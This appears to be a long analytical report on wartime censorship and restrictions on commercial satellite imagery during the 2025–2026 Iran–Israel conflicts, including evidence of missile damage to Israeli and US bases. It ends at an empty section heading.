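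Four days later two ministers, Itamar Ben-Gvir and Shlomo Karhi, announced that broadcasting from an impact site without written permission would be a criminal offence. When the attorney general asked them for the legal basis, they accused her of trying to block their efforts to stop foreign media from helping the enemy, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israel uses Iran war to escalate assaults on press* (2025).

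Foreign journalists fall under the same law as Israeli ones, but the censor has usually dealt with them only when they travelled with the army. In March 2026, Liebermann wrote in *How international news outlets report under Israel's military censor during wartime* that his network, CNN, had submitted no video since the new war began. CNN did have to stop showing interceptions live, which the censor had allowed after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The censor also banned live views of the skyline during alerts. Journalists could still show civilian damage if they withheld the exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *Tightened restrictions stifle press across Middle East, fogging coverage of war* (2026).

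The rules tightened again on 8 June 2026, when Iran and Israel exchanged fire after a two-month ceasefire. A new circular banned any information about missiles landing at military or strategic sites, or at sea, according to News Times' *Israel renews restrictions on war coverage* (2026). It also told journalists not to report the exact number of missiles in a volley. Anyone who knows the number fired and the number that landed can work out how well the defences performed.

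### Six missiles on five bases

Iran fired 550 ballistic missiles in the war of 13–24 June 2025, by the Israeli army's count, and 36 of them struck populated areas. Human Rights Watch's *Iran Missile Strikes on Israeli Civilians Likely War Crimes* (2025) groups together all the rest, which were intercepted, failed in flight, landed in open country, or struck on or near military targets. The public total therefore allowed for hits on bases but did not give their number or location.

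On 5 July the British newspaper The Telegraph reported that six missiles appeared to have directly hit five bases. Nuki, Butcher and Madadi had obtained radar data from Scher and Van Den Hoek's lab at Oregon State University. The sites were:

- Tel Nof, a major air base south of Rehovot
- Glilot, near Tel Aviv, home to the army's electronic intelligence unit, Unit 8200
- Zipporit, a camp near Nazareth
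- a base near the West Bank town of Tulkarem
- a base near Beit Nehemia in central Israel, which two missiles hit, according to Israel National News

The data did not show how severe the damage was. Scher cautioned that firm confirmation would require reporters at the bases or satellite photographs, according to Al-Quds' *Iran attacked five Israeli military bases during the 12-day war* (2025).

The Telegraph also estimated that the share of missiles getting through rose from about 2% early in the war to 16% by the seventh day. Experts suggested that Israel may have been rationing its interceptors, or that Iran may have improved its tactics or used better missiles. According to The Jerusalem Post, the share fell again in the last days, when Iran could no longer launch such large salvos. Adding the six hits on bases to the 36 in populated areas raises the share of missiles that got through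 over the whole war only from 6.5% to 7.6%, so the new information was mostly about where the missiles had landed.

The army refused to discuss interception rates or damage to its bases, but told The Telegraph that "all relevant units maintained functional continuity throughout the operation". On 8 July an Israeli military official, speaking anonymously to Reuters, acknowledged for the first time that missiles had hit bases. The official said that the missiles had struck "very few" sites and that all of them still worked, but would not name them, according to Israel Hayom's *Israeli military official admits* (2025).

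These statements are compatible with the radar data, because they concern function and the radar measures physical change. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) reports that the army had used nearly the same wording on 14 June, the second day of the war. The army had not said that no missile had hit a base, but a reader who inferred this would have been misled.

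The Jerusalem Post said it had independently confirmed the six hits but did not say how. Its Western sources said the missiles did less damage than the strikes of October 2024, and it reported that they caused no military casualties, partly because the army had dispersed its forces beforehand. This may well be true, but an Israeli newspaper can more easily get a report of light damage past the censor than a report of serious damage. The article is therefore better evidence that the missiles hit than that they did little harm.

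### Checking the hits with videos

France 24's investigators used videos, photographs and satellite images to locate 36 impacts in Israel, and published the results on 5 August. They classed 28 as civilian, four as military, three as energy infrastructure and one as a research institute. The army also counted 36, but this is a coincidence, because France 24 included impacts on beaches and fields while the army counted only those in populated areas.

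The four military cases add less to the radar findings than four independently confirmed hits would. For Tel Nof and Zipporit, France 24 relied on the same Oregon State data as The Telegraph. In the third case, a Fox News reporter said live on air that a missile had hit a building in the Kirya, the military headquarters in Tel Aviv, before a man made the crew turn the camera away. France 24 worked out from other images that the missile had struck a 32-storey residential tower next door.

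Only the fourth case includes new evidence of a hit on a base. A video posted on Facebook on 17 June shows a missile landing on Camp Moshe Dayan, north of Tel Aviv, and photographs on Telegram show a damaged hangar there. This camp also houses Unit 8200, so the hit may be the one that the radar researchers placed at Glilot.

Airwars, a British group that documents civilian harm, is not an independent check here, though it sometimes is for such claims. It archived the France 24 report and, in its own record of three deaths at the Haifa oil refinery, credited France 24 with locating the strike.

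The refinery's owner disclosed more than the army did. It told the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange that the plant would not be fully working until October and estimated the damage at $150–200 million, but nobody had to make a comparable disclosure about Tel Nof.

### Free images of the 2026 damage

On 22 May 2026, six weeks into the ceasefire, Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported damage to several bases and noted that the censor had approved the report. The evidence came from Sentinel-2 images that Soar, a mapping company, had analysed and posted. They showed damage in two areas of Ramat David, an air base in the north. Soar thought the air force had used one area for support vehicles and the other for refuelling and servicing fighter jets.

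At Nevatim, the images showed damage to a small defensive position by 25 March. At Mishar, a Unit 8200 base near Safed, a structure changed between 5 and 10 March, which Soar took as a sign of a possible strike. A fire burned for several days at Camp Shimshon from 10 March, the day the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah said it had attacked the camp with drones. Soar ruled out a grass fire because sharper images from earlier years showed little vegetation at the site. This inference is reasonable, but it does not identify what burned.

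The censor cleared the report while President Trump was threatening to resume the war. In the same report, a senior defence official predicted repeated rounds of fighting with Iran. The censor must have thought the details were harmless, or that there was little point in suppressing images anyone could download.

Ramat David was in the news again within three weeks. Iran launched 24 missiles at Israel on the night of 7 June and the following morning. The army said every missile fired on Sunday night was intercepted or landed in open country, and it reported no impact near the base. But a Sentinel-2 image from 8 June showed a pale patch on a hangar roof that was not there on 5 June. An X user posted the image first, and Soar followed early on 9 June, according to i24NEWS's *Satellite imagery suggests possible damage to Israel's Ramat David Airbase*. Israeli outlets covered the image the same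 day, despite the new circular, and Ynet again noted that the censor had approved publication.

The army confirmed the damage on 10 June. *IDF confirms airbase was damaged during Iranian missile attack this week* (Fabian, 2026) reports the army's preliminary finding that fragments from an interception had fallen on a warehouse, with no direct hit, no injuries and no effect on the base's work. The army told Calcalist that the building held forklifts and technical equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had said they fired at least one missile at the base. The image does not show whether a warhead or heavy debris caused the damage, because either could leave a mark a few 10-metre pixels wide.

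The reports on both sets of 2026 images describe people comparing pictures from different dates. The June 2025 hits on five bases are the only Israeli cases that a program revealed by measuring change.

### Would the information help Iran aim?

The censor says it hides impact sites because publishing them would help enemies refine their targeting. The argument is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how widely the missiles scatter. Suppose missiles land around a point 300 metres from a small target, with a scatter (standard deviation) of 400 metres in each direction. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the chance of a hit is proportional to exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the aiming error and s the scatter. Correcting the aim would then raise the hit rate by only about a third. With a scatter of 100 metres, the same correction would make a hit about 90 times as likely.

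An attacker also needs several impacts to distinguish a consistent error from chance. With a scatter of 400 metres, an estimate of that error from four impacts would typically be off by about 200 metres in each direction.

The evidence suggests that many of Iran's missiles in 2025 were inaccurate. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, reviewed commercial satellite images and found that only a few of the about 30 missiles that got through hit anything of military significance, according to AAP's *Israel 'killed 30 Iran security chiefs, 11 scientists'*. But Raviv Drucker, a prominent Israeli television journalist, said Israelis did not realise how precise the Iranians had been because reporters could not cover the many hits on bases. Eveleth could miss small damage in satellite images, and Drucker could not publish his examples, so outsiders cannot easily resolve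 the disagreement.

Israeli officials have said that Iran tried to correct its fire, but the public evidence is mainly about hacked security cameras, not news reports or social media posts. In June 2025 Refael Franco, a former cybersecurity official, said on the radio that Iranians had spent the previous two or three days trying to connect to cameras to see where their missiles landed and improve their precision. Antoniuk points out in *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes* that Franco offered no specific evidence.

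Firmer evidence came later from companies that track hackers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, found that a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry had gained access to live camera feeds from Jerusalem on 17 June 2025. Amazon's researchers believe this helped prepare a missile attack on 23 June, according to SecurityWeek. That would be choosing targets in advance, not correcting fire. The clearest reported case of Iran watching an impact was at the Weizmann Institute, a research centre in Rehovot. Iran had reportedly taken over a street camera facing the building just before its missile struck, according to Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026).

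Check Point, an Israeli security company, recorded a surge in attempts to hack cameras in Israel and the Gulf from 28 February 2026, the day the new war began. It said similar activity in 2025 was "likely" meant to assess damage or correct aim. Israel's cyber directorate counted about 50 hacked cameras in three weeks of the 2026 war and said officials had quickly dealt with them, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

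This is good evidence that Iran wanted to see where its missiles landed and sometimes could. It does not show that any particular missile hit because Iran had seen an earlier one miss. The rise from 2% to 16% does not show this either, since a missile can get past the interceptors and still miss its target. The cameras give some support to the censor's case, because Iran would probably not have used them if it already had all the information it needed. But no rule for journalists could stop Iran from getting information through the cameras.

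A better security argument for censorship is that knowing where missiles landed would help Iran decide how many to fire and at which base. Even with inaccurate missiles, Iran would gain from learning that most of a salvo had reached Nevatim while few had reached Tel Aviv. This argument still applies after a ceasefire, since Iran might attack the same bases again, as it did in 2026.

Other motives are plausible too. Mairav Zonszein of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, said that the censor helps the military build a narrative of success, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026). Enforcement has been uneven. According to +972 Magazine's reporting for 2025, the far-right broadcaster Channel 14 repeatedly published combat plans and details of intelligence tools that security officials judged to have done actual harm, and the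 authorities never penalised it.

### How long the secrets lasted

| Damage | Date of hit | Public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevatim, 2024 | 1 October | 4 October | 3 days |
| Five bases, 2025 | 13–24 June | 5 July | 11–22 days |
| Mishar, 2026 | 5–10 March | 22 May | 73–78 days |
| Nevatim, 2026 | By 25 March | 22 May | At least 58 days |
| Ramat David, June 2026 | 7–8 June | 9 June | 1–2 days |

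The public report of the March damage came from Ynet. Soar may have posted some images earlier, and Copernicus released some Sentinel data on Israel and Gaza late, so the censor may not have caused the whole delay.

Iran's commanders could not have used the report on the five bases to adjust their fire in June 2025, because it appeared after the war ended. The free radar data would have come too slowly to help them much during the 12 days of fighting. They may still have known about some hits from cameras, agents or another country's satellites. Iranian officials claimed to have struck 16 strategic sites, but they had reason to exaggerate, and the claim does not show what they knew. In October 2024, by contrast, the picture of Nevatim was public within three days, soon enough to help Iran plan another attack.

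In 2025, censorship most clearly kept information from the Israeli public. People who lived near a base could see smoke, and some posted videos, but their newspapers could not name the bases. After The Telegraph named them, Israeli outlets repeated the names and attributed them to the British paper. Even after that, when the Israeli news site Walla reported in August 2025 that the prime minister's office at the Kirya was unusable and needed renovation, it did not say what had happened to the office.

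## Limits on satellite images during the 2026 Iran war

Israel's censor can stop Israeli newspapers from naming damaged bases, but it has no authority over a company in San Francisco that sells satellite images of them. During the 2026 war, American satellite companies themselves stopped supplying the press with new images of the region, first for days and then for months. These limits hid damage to American bases, as well as damage done by American and Israeli weapons in Iran, Gaza and Lebanon.

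### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

The war began on 28 February. On 2 March CNN published a satellite image of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. *Blind Spots* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports that the Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. Planet, a company with more than 200 satellites, supplied much of the imagery used in the first week's reporting.

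On 6 March, Planet told customers that it would hold back new images of "the Gulf States and adjacent conflict zones" for 96 hours. AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) quotes the notice, which explicitly exempted Iran from the delay. Four days later, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and "nearby allied bases". By then, according to Arana's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), the newest Planet images of a zone running from Egypt to the Gulf states, Turkey and Djibouti dated from 6 March.

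On 4 April Planet replaced the delay with an indefinite hold. The hold covered images dating back to 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended, according to Shakil (2026) in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Until then, the company would release images case by case, for urgent needs or "in the public interest".

By 4 April, the 14-day delay had expired for all images taken up to 21 March. Because of its starting date, the new hold covered nearly two weeks of images that were old enough for release under Planet's rule from the previous month.

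Vantor, the largest American imaging company, restricted its images under a standing policy rather than through a series of announcements. AFP reported that the company had never released images of American or allied bases. In wartime it may also limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of places where allied forces are operating or that an enemy is targeting. Early in the war Vantor gave the press some sharp images, mostly of damage in Iran. Susanne Hake, a Vantor executive, wrote in early March that widely available imagery makes it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". CJR found that the company's occasional releases of images from the Gulf had stopped within days.

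In *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*, Koettl, a visual investigator at The New York Times, writes that five American providers cut off high-resolution images of Iran and its neighbours soon after the war began. Koettl says the blackout applied to customers who regularly publish images, such as news outlets and think tanks. MigNews (2026), an Israeli site summarising an investigation by the Times, lists gaps far from Iran as well, in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and at Edwards air base in California.

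### What outsiders could get by December

The evidence on when the limits ended is thin and partly contradictory. On 5 July SatNews reported that Planet had quietly reopened its Middle East archive. Planet's satellites had kept photographing the region, and the company had stored the data but blocked access to it. If the report is right, customers gained access to images from the missing months, and a picture taken on 9 March became available after about 118 days. But SatNews quotes no statement from Planet, and the United States resumed its attacks on Iran two days after the report.

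Apollo Mapping, which resells images from several satellite operators, offers better evidence for the autumn. In its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, dated 6 October, the company told customers that for six months it had been unable to deliver high-resolution images for certain zones. It said these zones, which covered parts of the Middle East and some places in Europe and North America, had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks. A reseller has to know what it can deliver, but it also has a reason to sound encouraging. Apollo Mapping did not say whose restrictions had eased, and it still offered to check each order individually.

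Planet was releasing some recent pictures by then, including one of a Saudi airport on 18 September that illustrates *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). The article, published on 12 November, describes continuing restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) gave a similar account on 30 November, as did the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il on 2 December.

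These late reports are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be. Abdel-Ghani was summarising the video by Ballinger and Toombs, and NEWSru.co.il also relied on The New York Times, so neither shows that anyone had tried to order pictures again in December. The restrictions were most likely still in place but narrower than in the spring. Some new high-resolution pictures of the region were on sale, but a newsroom could not count on getting one of a particular base after a particular strike.

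### Who asked for the limits

Planet's explanation for its restrictions changed between March and April. When it extended the delay to 14 days, a spokesperson said the company had consulted "experts inside and outside of government" but had not acted on a request from any government entity, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. In April, Planet told customers by email that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold".

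Both statements may be true, since they concern different decisions. But a company that consults officials before deciding can learn what they want without receiving a request. It is also hard to know how freely a company acted when it says it complied "voluntarily" and the government asking is a major customer.

Vantor's denial is harder to reconcile with Planet's email. Vantor told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it, and told AFP that it "independently determines" its controls. Either Planet was wrong about "all" providers, Vantor was using a narrow definition of contact, or Vantor's statement was false. Since Vantor was already withholding pictures of American bases, officials may have seen no need to ask. According to MigNews, representatives of the US intelligence agencies have also confirmed that they give companies "guidance" on sensitive areas, which falls somewhere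 between a request and no contact.

The government has done little to clear this up. The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on intelligence matters. The Commerce Department and several intelligence agencies declined to answer CJR's questions, and the White House's National Security Council did not reply. The wording of the request is public only because Planet gave a journalist the text of its email.

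### Licences and shutter control

The US government could instead have ordered satellite operators to restrict their images. Since 1992, every American operator of a commercial imaging satellite has needed a licence from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The licence lets the government restrict imaging on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control. American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop a newspaper from publishing something, but CJR explains that an order to a satellite operator largely avoids this problem because the operator is not a publisher.

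The government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all its images of Afghanistan, a tactic that KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, calls "buy-to-deny". Newspapers could not buy the pictures, and the government did not have to justify an order.

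Buying up all the images would be much harder now, because companies in many countries sell them. American rules have gradually taken account of this. US law sets a special limit on how much detail American companies may show of one country, Israel. NOAA relaxed that limit from 2 metres to 0.4 metres after acknowledging that 12 companies in eight countries already offered sharper images. In 2020 the government also changed its licensing rules, recognising that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data. It narrowed its own powers and promised that any restriction would apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

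A formal order in 2026 would have had to cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary, and an indefinite hold on images from Egypt to the Gulf would have been difficult to defend on those terms. An informal request does not have to meet this standard, and it leaves the company to explain the decision to its customers. This is probably the main reason the government has never used shutter control, although no official has said so.

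Government requests to restrict images work because satellite operators depend on government money. According to MigNews, American defence and intelligence agencies supply up to 59% of some operators' revenue. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% in 2025 and is the fastest-growing part of the company. This income is insecure. In September 2025, Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* reported that a congressional bill would restore money the White House had cut from the National Reconnaissance Office's budget for commercial images. Six months later, companies that depended on that budget had to decide how to respond to the same administration's requests.

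Congress may turn the informal arrangement into a rule. On 20 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill that would stop companies under contract with the US government from releasing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". The bill would effectively end the companies' freedom to regulate themselves, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*. The committee's summary mentions only companies with government contracts, however, so an operator could escape the rule by giving up that income, though few large operators could afford to. The radar company ICEYE asked for commercial operators to have "a seat at the table", and Vantor said it was reviewing the text.

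### The delays on free European data

The free Copernicus data that investigators used instead also came with restrictions, though much milder ones. Logan Williams, a researcher at Bellingcat, checked when Sentinel images of different places became available, and found four areas where the EU was releasing them 24 hours late. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, gives these details:

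| Area | Start of delay | Sentinel-2 (optical) | Sentinel-1 (radar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea | 2025 | Delayed | Not delayed |
| Gulf of Aden and western Arabian Sea | 2025 | Delayed | Not delayed |
| Eastern Mediterranean, all of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 28 March 2026 | Delayed | Delayed |
| Gulf of Oman | 15 July 2026 | Delayed | Delayed |

Researchers first noticed the 2025 delays in March and April of that year, after the United States began a naval and air campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. Those delays affected only optical images. In 2026 the EU extended the delays to radar images, so the data used to make the damage maps of Iran and the Gulf are also subject to political control.

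The Gulf of Oman delay is the only one with a known legal text. American officials asked Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, for the delay on 26 May, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). On 13 July, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted Decision 2026/1716. A Spanish copy of the decision (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the European Commission to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data by 24 hours from acquisition, and lists the coordinates of the area. The zone that Williams found is larger than the one in the decision, perhaps partly because Copernicus distributes its optical images in large fixed squares.

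The official journal published the decision on 14 July. On 29 July the EU issued a correction that withdrew it from publication and removed it from the Council's record, but a Council of the EU page still lists the decision by number and title. The images continued to arrive a day late after the correction.

The EU never announced the delay that covers Gaza. When Williams asked, a spokesperson said that the delay had nothing to do with events in Gaza and was meant to "mitigate possible threats" from the war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours and threats to European interests. All member states had to agree to such decisions, which would last "as long as necessary". The spokesperson would not say whether the delay was meant to protect American ships in the eastern Mediterranean, or whether there were other delays.

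The delay is plausibly meant to hide ships, because all four areas are mostly sea. A ship moving at 15 knots travels about 670 kilometres in 24 hours, so a day-old picture is nearly useless for aiming at it. A bombed warehouse doesn't move, and one more day makes little difference to someone mapping damage from satellites that return every few days. The delay therefore hides moving targets while doing fairly little to limit what the public can learn about the damage.

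The delay still hinders people following events as they happen. In late October 2026 Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron, in the West Bank. Sentinel-2 photographed the city on 26 October, but the picture of its western half did not appear until the next day. But the delay cannot explain why the damage at Mishar and Nevatim stayed out of the Israeli press until May, because Sentinel-2 had photographed both before the delay began on 28 March.

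### What a longer hold protects

Planet said in March that it wanted to keep its pictures from being "tactically leveraged by adversarial actors" against allied troops and civilians. This is a serious reason, because Iran was firing at bases where thousands of people lived. MigNews reports that data from foreign satellites helped Iran carry out strikes that killed people at those bases. A picture a few hours old can show which hangars are full and where troops have put up tents.

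Most critics accept a short delay to keep adversaries from using commercial images for targeting. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that nobody should want adversaries to use the images that way, and he welcomed Planet's openness about its policy. But he objected to the length of the hold. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he said. "I'm not sure that the indefinite hold does."

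An invented example supports his argument about moving targets. Suppose Iran can get a picture of a base every four days from its own satellites or a foreign supplier. Ignoring delivery times, its newest picture will be two days old on average. Daily pictures from Planet would reduce that to half a day, which could be valuable. But if Planet releases its pictures 14 days late, they will always be at least ten days older than Iran's newest picture, so they will show nothing new about where aircraft or people are now.

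The case for a longer hold is stronger for fixed targets. A large radar may take months to replace, so a two-week-old picture shows that it is out of action almost as well as a fresh one. An old picture can also show which shelters the missiles missed. This information would be useful whenever fighting resumed, as it did in June and again in July, so Planet was right not to assume that the April ceasefire had ended the danger.

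A longer hold on satellite images would also give Iran more time to learn about the damage by other means. If another satellite has a 10% chance of getting a usable picture each day, the chance that it will fail for 14 days in a row is about 23%, and for 60 days it is below 0.2%. A long hold therefore keeps an enemy ignorant only if it has almost no other source, and Iran had several. Iran has its own satellite images and, according to press reports, received others from China. CJR found no evidence that Iran's forces had used pictures from any American company. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US government's Office of Space Commerce, made the same point about China in December, according to NEWSru.co.il.

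The area covered by the hold is at least as hard to justify as its duration. Iran can send someone to inspect a factory in Isfahan that American bombs have hit, so it does not need satellite images to learn of the damage. Withholding images of Iran could still hide an American operation inside the country or ships near its coast, and a company may find one large zone easier to manage than many small ones. But neither reason explains withholding images of Iranian cities for months. Vantor's early releases also suggest that the industry did not consider images of damage in Iran especially dangerous.

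The critics suspect that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. Early pictures had shown more damage to American bases than officials had acknowledged, and had helped link the United States to the strike on a school in Minab. Lair guessed that such revelations were probably behind the indefinite hold. Bill Greer, a former employee of the company that is now Vantor, told CJR that the policy was "more about restricting our own view of what's going on". Ballinger and Toombs argue that the government did not want people to see the aftermath of American strikes on schools and homes. Greer has since co-founded a non-profit satellite project that would benefit if people stopped trusting the big companies, but Lair has no such obvious interest.

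No public document proves this motive. The first delay came four days after the picture of Port Shuaiba, which fits the motive, but it fits the security explanation equally well because Iran was attacking the same bases that week. The decision to cut off customers who publish is also ambiguous, because Iran can see published pictures for free but can't see those in an insurer's files. Backdating the limits to 9 March and including Iran itself are stronger evidence for the critics, because protecting troops explains neither very well.

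Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, "when narratives are still contested". Even Planet's original delay of 96 hours was longer than that. If Strick is right, then on 6 March the press lost its best chance to challenge official accounts, and the later extensions mainly hurt slower work, such as counting damaged buildings or investigating possible war crimes. But the first 72 hours are also when images are most useful to missile crews.

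Planet replied that it was doing everything it could "to restore access to as many customers as possible" while reducing the risk of misuse and respecting the government's request. It also said its case-by-case releases were in line with other companies' media policies. These releases make the hold less restrictive, but they let a company with large defence contracts decide which damage it is in the public interest to show.

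Planet had delayed images before. It delayed those of Gaza by 30 days, though it still covered the territory extensively. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, called the 2026 limits "business as usual" and said the only difference was that the public knew about them. The method was not new, but CJR describes the area and duration of the limits as unprecedented.

### Customers look elsewhere

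Journalists soon began buying images elsewhere, through resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany or from Airbus in France, which charges a few hundred dollars for a single image. To investigate Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, Chris Osieck and colleagues combined free weather-satellite data with videos of the smoke, and New Lines Magazine bought sharper images from Airbus where it needed them. Airbus would not discuss its policy on the region, so customers could not be sure it would keep selling them images.

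Free satellite images could not fully replace high-resolution ones. According to Columbro, Joseph Clark, a journalist at The Economist, says that careful analysis can sometimes get equivalent information from Copernicus data. But people are far too small to see in these free images. High-resolution images have shown traces of a massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher and crowds at aid points in Gaza, both of which would be a blur in a Sentinel-2 image. Abdel-Ghani adds that without sharp images it is difficult to tell what kind of building a strike destroyed or what weapon was used.

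The American companies also lost customers outside the press. Energy traders, insurers and shipping firms switched to European suppliers, many because they needed to monitor the Strait of Hormuz, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. The reason for a hold hardly matters to these customers, because a supplier that may stop delivering in a crisis is of little use to them.

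The Gulf governments had similar worries, but changing suppliers does not make them independent. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes five radar satellites that the Emirati company Space42 brought into full operation in June. They can resolve objects 25 centimetres across, and Washington cannot switch them off. But Space42 built them with ICEYE, a Finnish company, and Finland belongs to the EU, which had just delayed images at Washington's request. The hold did not prompt the project, since the first satellite was launched in August 2024.

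It is too early to say that the American industry has suffered lasting harm. Planet has won a contract from Germany's interior ministry that, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026), gives the German government its own satellite capacity and a data platform on European servers. A government can protect itself against a future hold by paying for exclusive access, but few newsrooms could afford it.

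Greer's group, Common Space, hopes to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers without using government money. The group would first have to raise the funds and find a country outside American control to license the satellite. It would also need safeguards against misuse, so it would itself have to decide which pictures to delay and for how long.

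## Damage to US bases in the Gulf and the images that showed it

American companies withheld their pictures of the region, but Iranian news agencies with ties to the state had been posting sharp satellite images of damaged American bases on social media since the start of the war. By May, these images had become the main public evidence of the damage Iranian missiles and drones had done to the bases.

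The US military had released little other information. On 28 February, the first day of the war, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its forces had "successfully defended against" hundreds of missiles and drones (Army Times, 2026).

### The Washington Post count

The Washington Post published the most detailed count on 6 May, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* reprints the article with its method. The reporters started with 128 Iranian images and checked that each showed the place named in its caption. They then looked for the same damage in Sentinel-2 images, using several of the satellite's visible and infrared bands. They also compared the Iranian images with Planet's sharper ones where they could, but few of those were available after 8 March.

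The comparison supported 109 of the images and was inconclusive for the other 19, which the reporters left out of the damage count. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the images. A separate search of Planet's images found ten damaged structures that Iran had not shown. The damage count came to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, in images taken up to 14 April.

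More than half of the damage was at the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain and at three bases in Kuwait. An American official suggested these two countries may have suffered most because they had let US forces attack Iran from their territory. The damaged structures and equipment included barracks, hangars, fuel stores, Patriot air defence equipment and radomes, the domes that protect antennas.

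The reporters counted cautiously, recording only one damaged structure when they had no sharp image to compare with the Iranian picture, even if that picture seemed to show several. They also left out refineries and bases that only allied forces operated. Sam Lair and William Goodhind, an investigator with the research project Contested Ground, checked the results. But 218 of the 228 items, or 96%, came from pictures that Iran had chosen to release.

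The ten extra structures could help estimate how much damage Iran left out. Suppose Planet's early images showed 50 damaged structures and Iran had published pictures of 40 of them. Iran's pictures would then cover about 80% of the damage, and the 207 structures in them would imply a true total of about 259. The reporters did not publish how many structures both sources showed, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures. Even with those figures, the estimate would probably be too low, because both sources are likely to miss small damage.

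The Sentinel-2 check is good evidence that something changed at each place, since Iran cannot alter the European archive. It is weaker evidence about the details, because 10-metre pixels are too coarse to confirm the size of a hole in a roof. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have let his team analyse the damage more precisely and be fully confident that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

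### What software could have done

The reporters did most of this work by hand, laying the Iranian images over older pictures of the same bases. A program could have done the overlaying by finding distinctive points in both pictures, such as the corners of a runway, and stretching one picture until the points matched. Software could also have subtracted earlier Sentinel-2 images from later ones to highlight new burn marks. Ballinger's radar test might have settled some of the 19 inconclusive cases, though it often misses small damage.

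Automation would probably have helped most in finding damage that Iran had not shown, but it would have saved less work here than in a search across a whole country. If each of the 15 sites covered 25 square kilometres, together they would fill only 0.6% of a standard Sentinel-1 image. The reporters already knew where the bases were, and they knew from Iran's captions which ones to look at. Software would also have produced false alarms, because troops leaving a base move tents, vehicles and containers. Someone would still have had to work out which changes were damage and whether American forces used the damaged buildings.

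### Rival counts

Other news organisations had already published lower figures, and some later found damage at more sites. They were mostly counting different things:

| News organisation | Published in 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | First weeks of the war | Strikes at 14 military sites or air defence installations |
| NBC News | Late April | About 100 targets hit at 11 bases |
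| CNN | About a week before the Post | 16 damaged installations |
| The Washington Post | 6 May | 228 damaged structures or pieces of equipment at 15 sites |
| BBC Verify | 1 June | 20 damaged sites in eight countries |
| Associated Press (AP) | 31 October | More than 115 damaging strikes on 26 sites, through August |

NBC's figure depended less on reporters examining images. According to The Aviationist's *Report Claims Iranian F-5 Bombed U.S. Base in Kuwait* (2026), NBC drew on American officials, congressional aides and an assessment by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. NBC also reported that an Iranian F-5 fighter had bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait. The Post found a damaged power plant at that base, but a picture of the damage does not show whether a jet, a missile or a drone caused it.

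BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, used videos, older Planet images and images from non-American suppliers. Graphic Online's *Iran attacks damage 20 US military sites since start of war* reports the team's findings and adds that some analysts put the number of damaged bases as high as 28. AP's *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (Reo, Magdy and Toropin, 2026) combines images from several satellite companies with interviews with four officials in the region.

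Some of the rise from 14 sites to 26 reflects new attacks, including those of July and August. But AP also counted "other sites with U.S. equipment", and later investigators had more time and more pictures, so the rise does not measure how quickly the damage grew. A single strike can damage several buildings, so AP's 115 strikes are compatible with the Post's 228 damaged items.

The wording changed as other outlets repeated the counts. BBC Verify reported damage to three THAAD batteries, which shoot down ballistic missiles. The United States is known to have only eight. A few days later Asenjo Domínguez (2026), in *The military cost of the Iran war for the United States*, wrote that Iran had destroyed all three batteries. AP's account is more careful, describing one radar in Jordan as "said to be destroyed" and another in Qatar as badly damaged, with its final state unclear.

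### The official response

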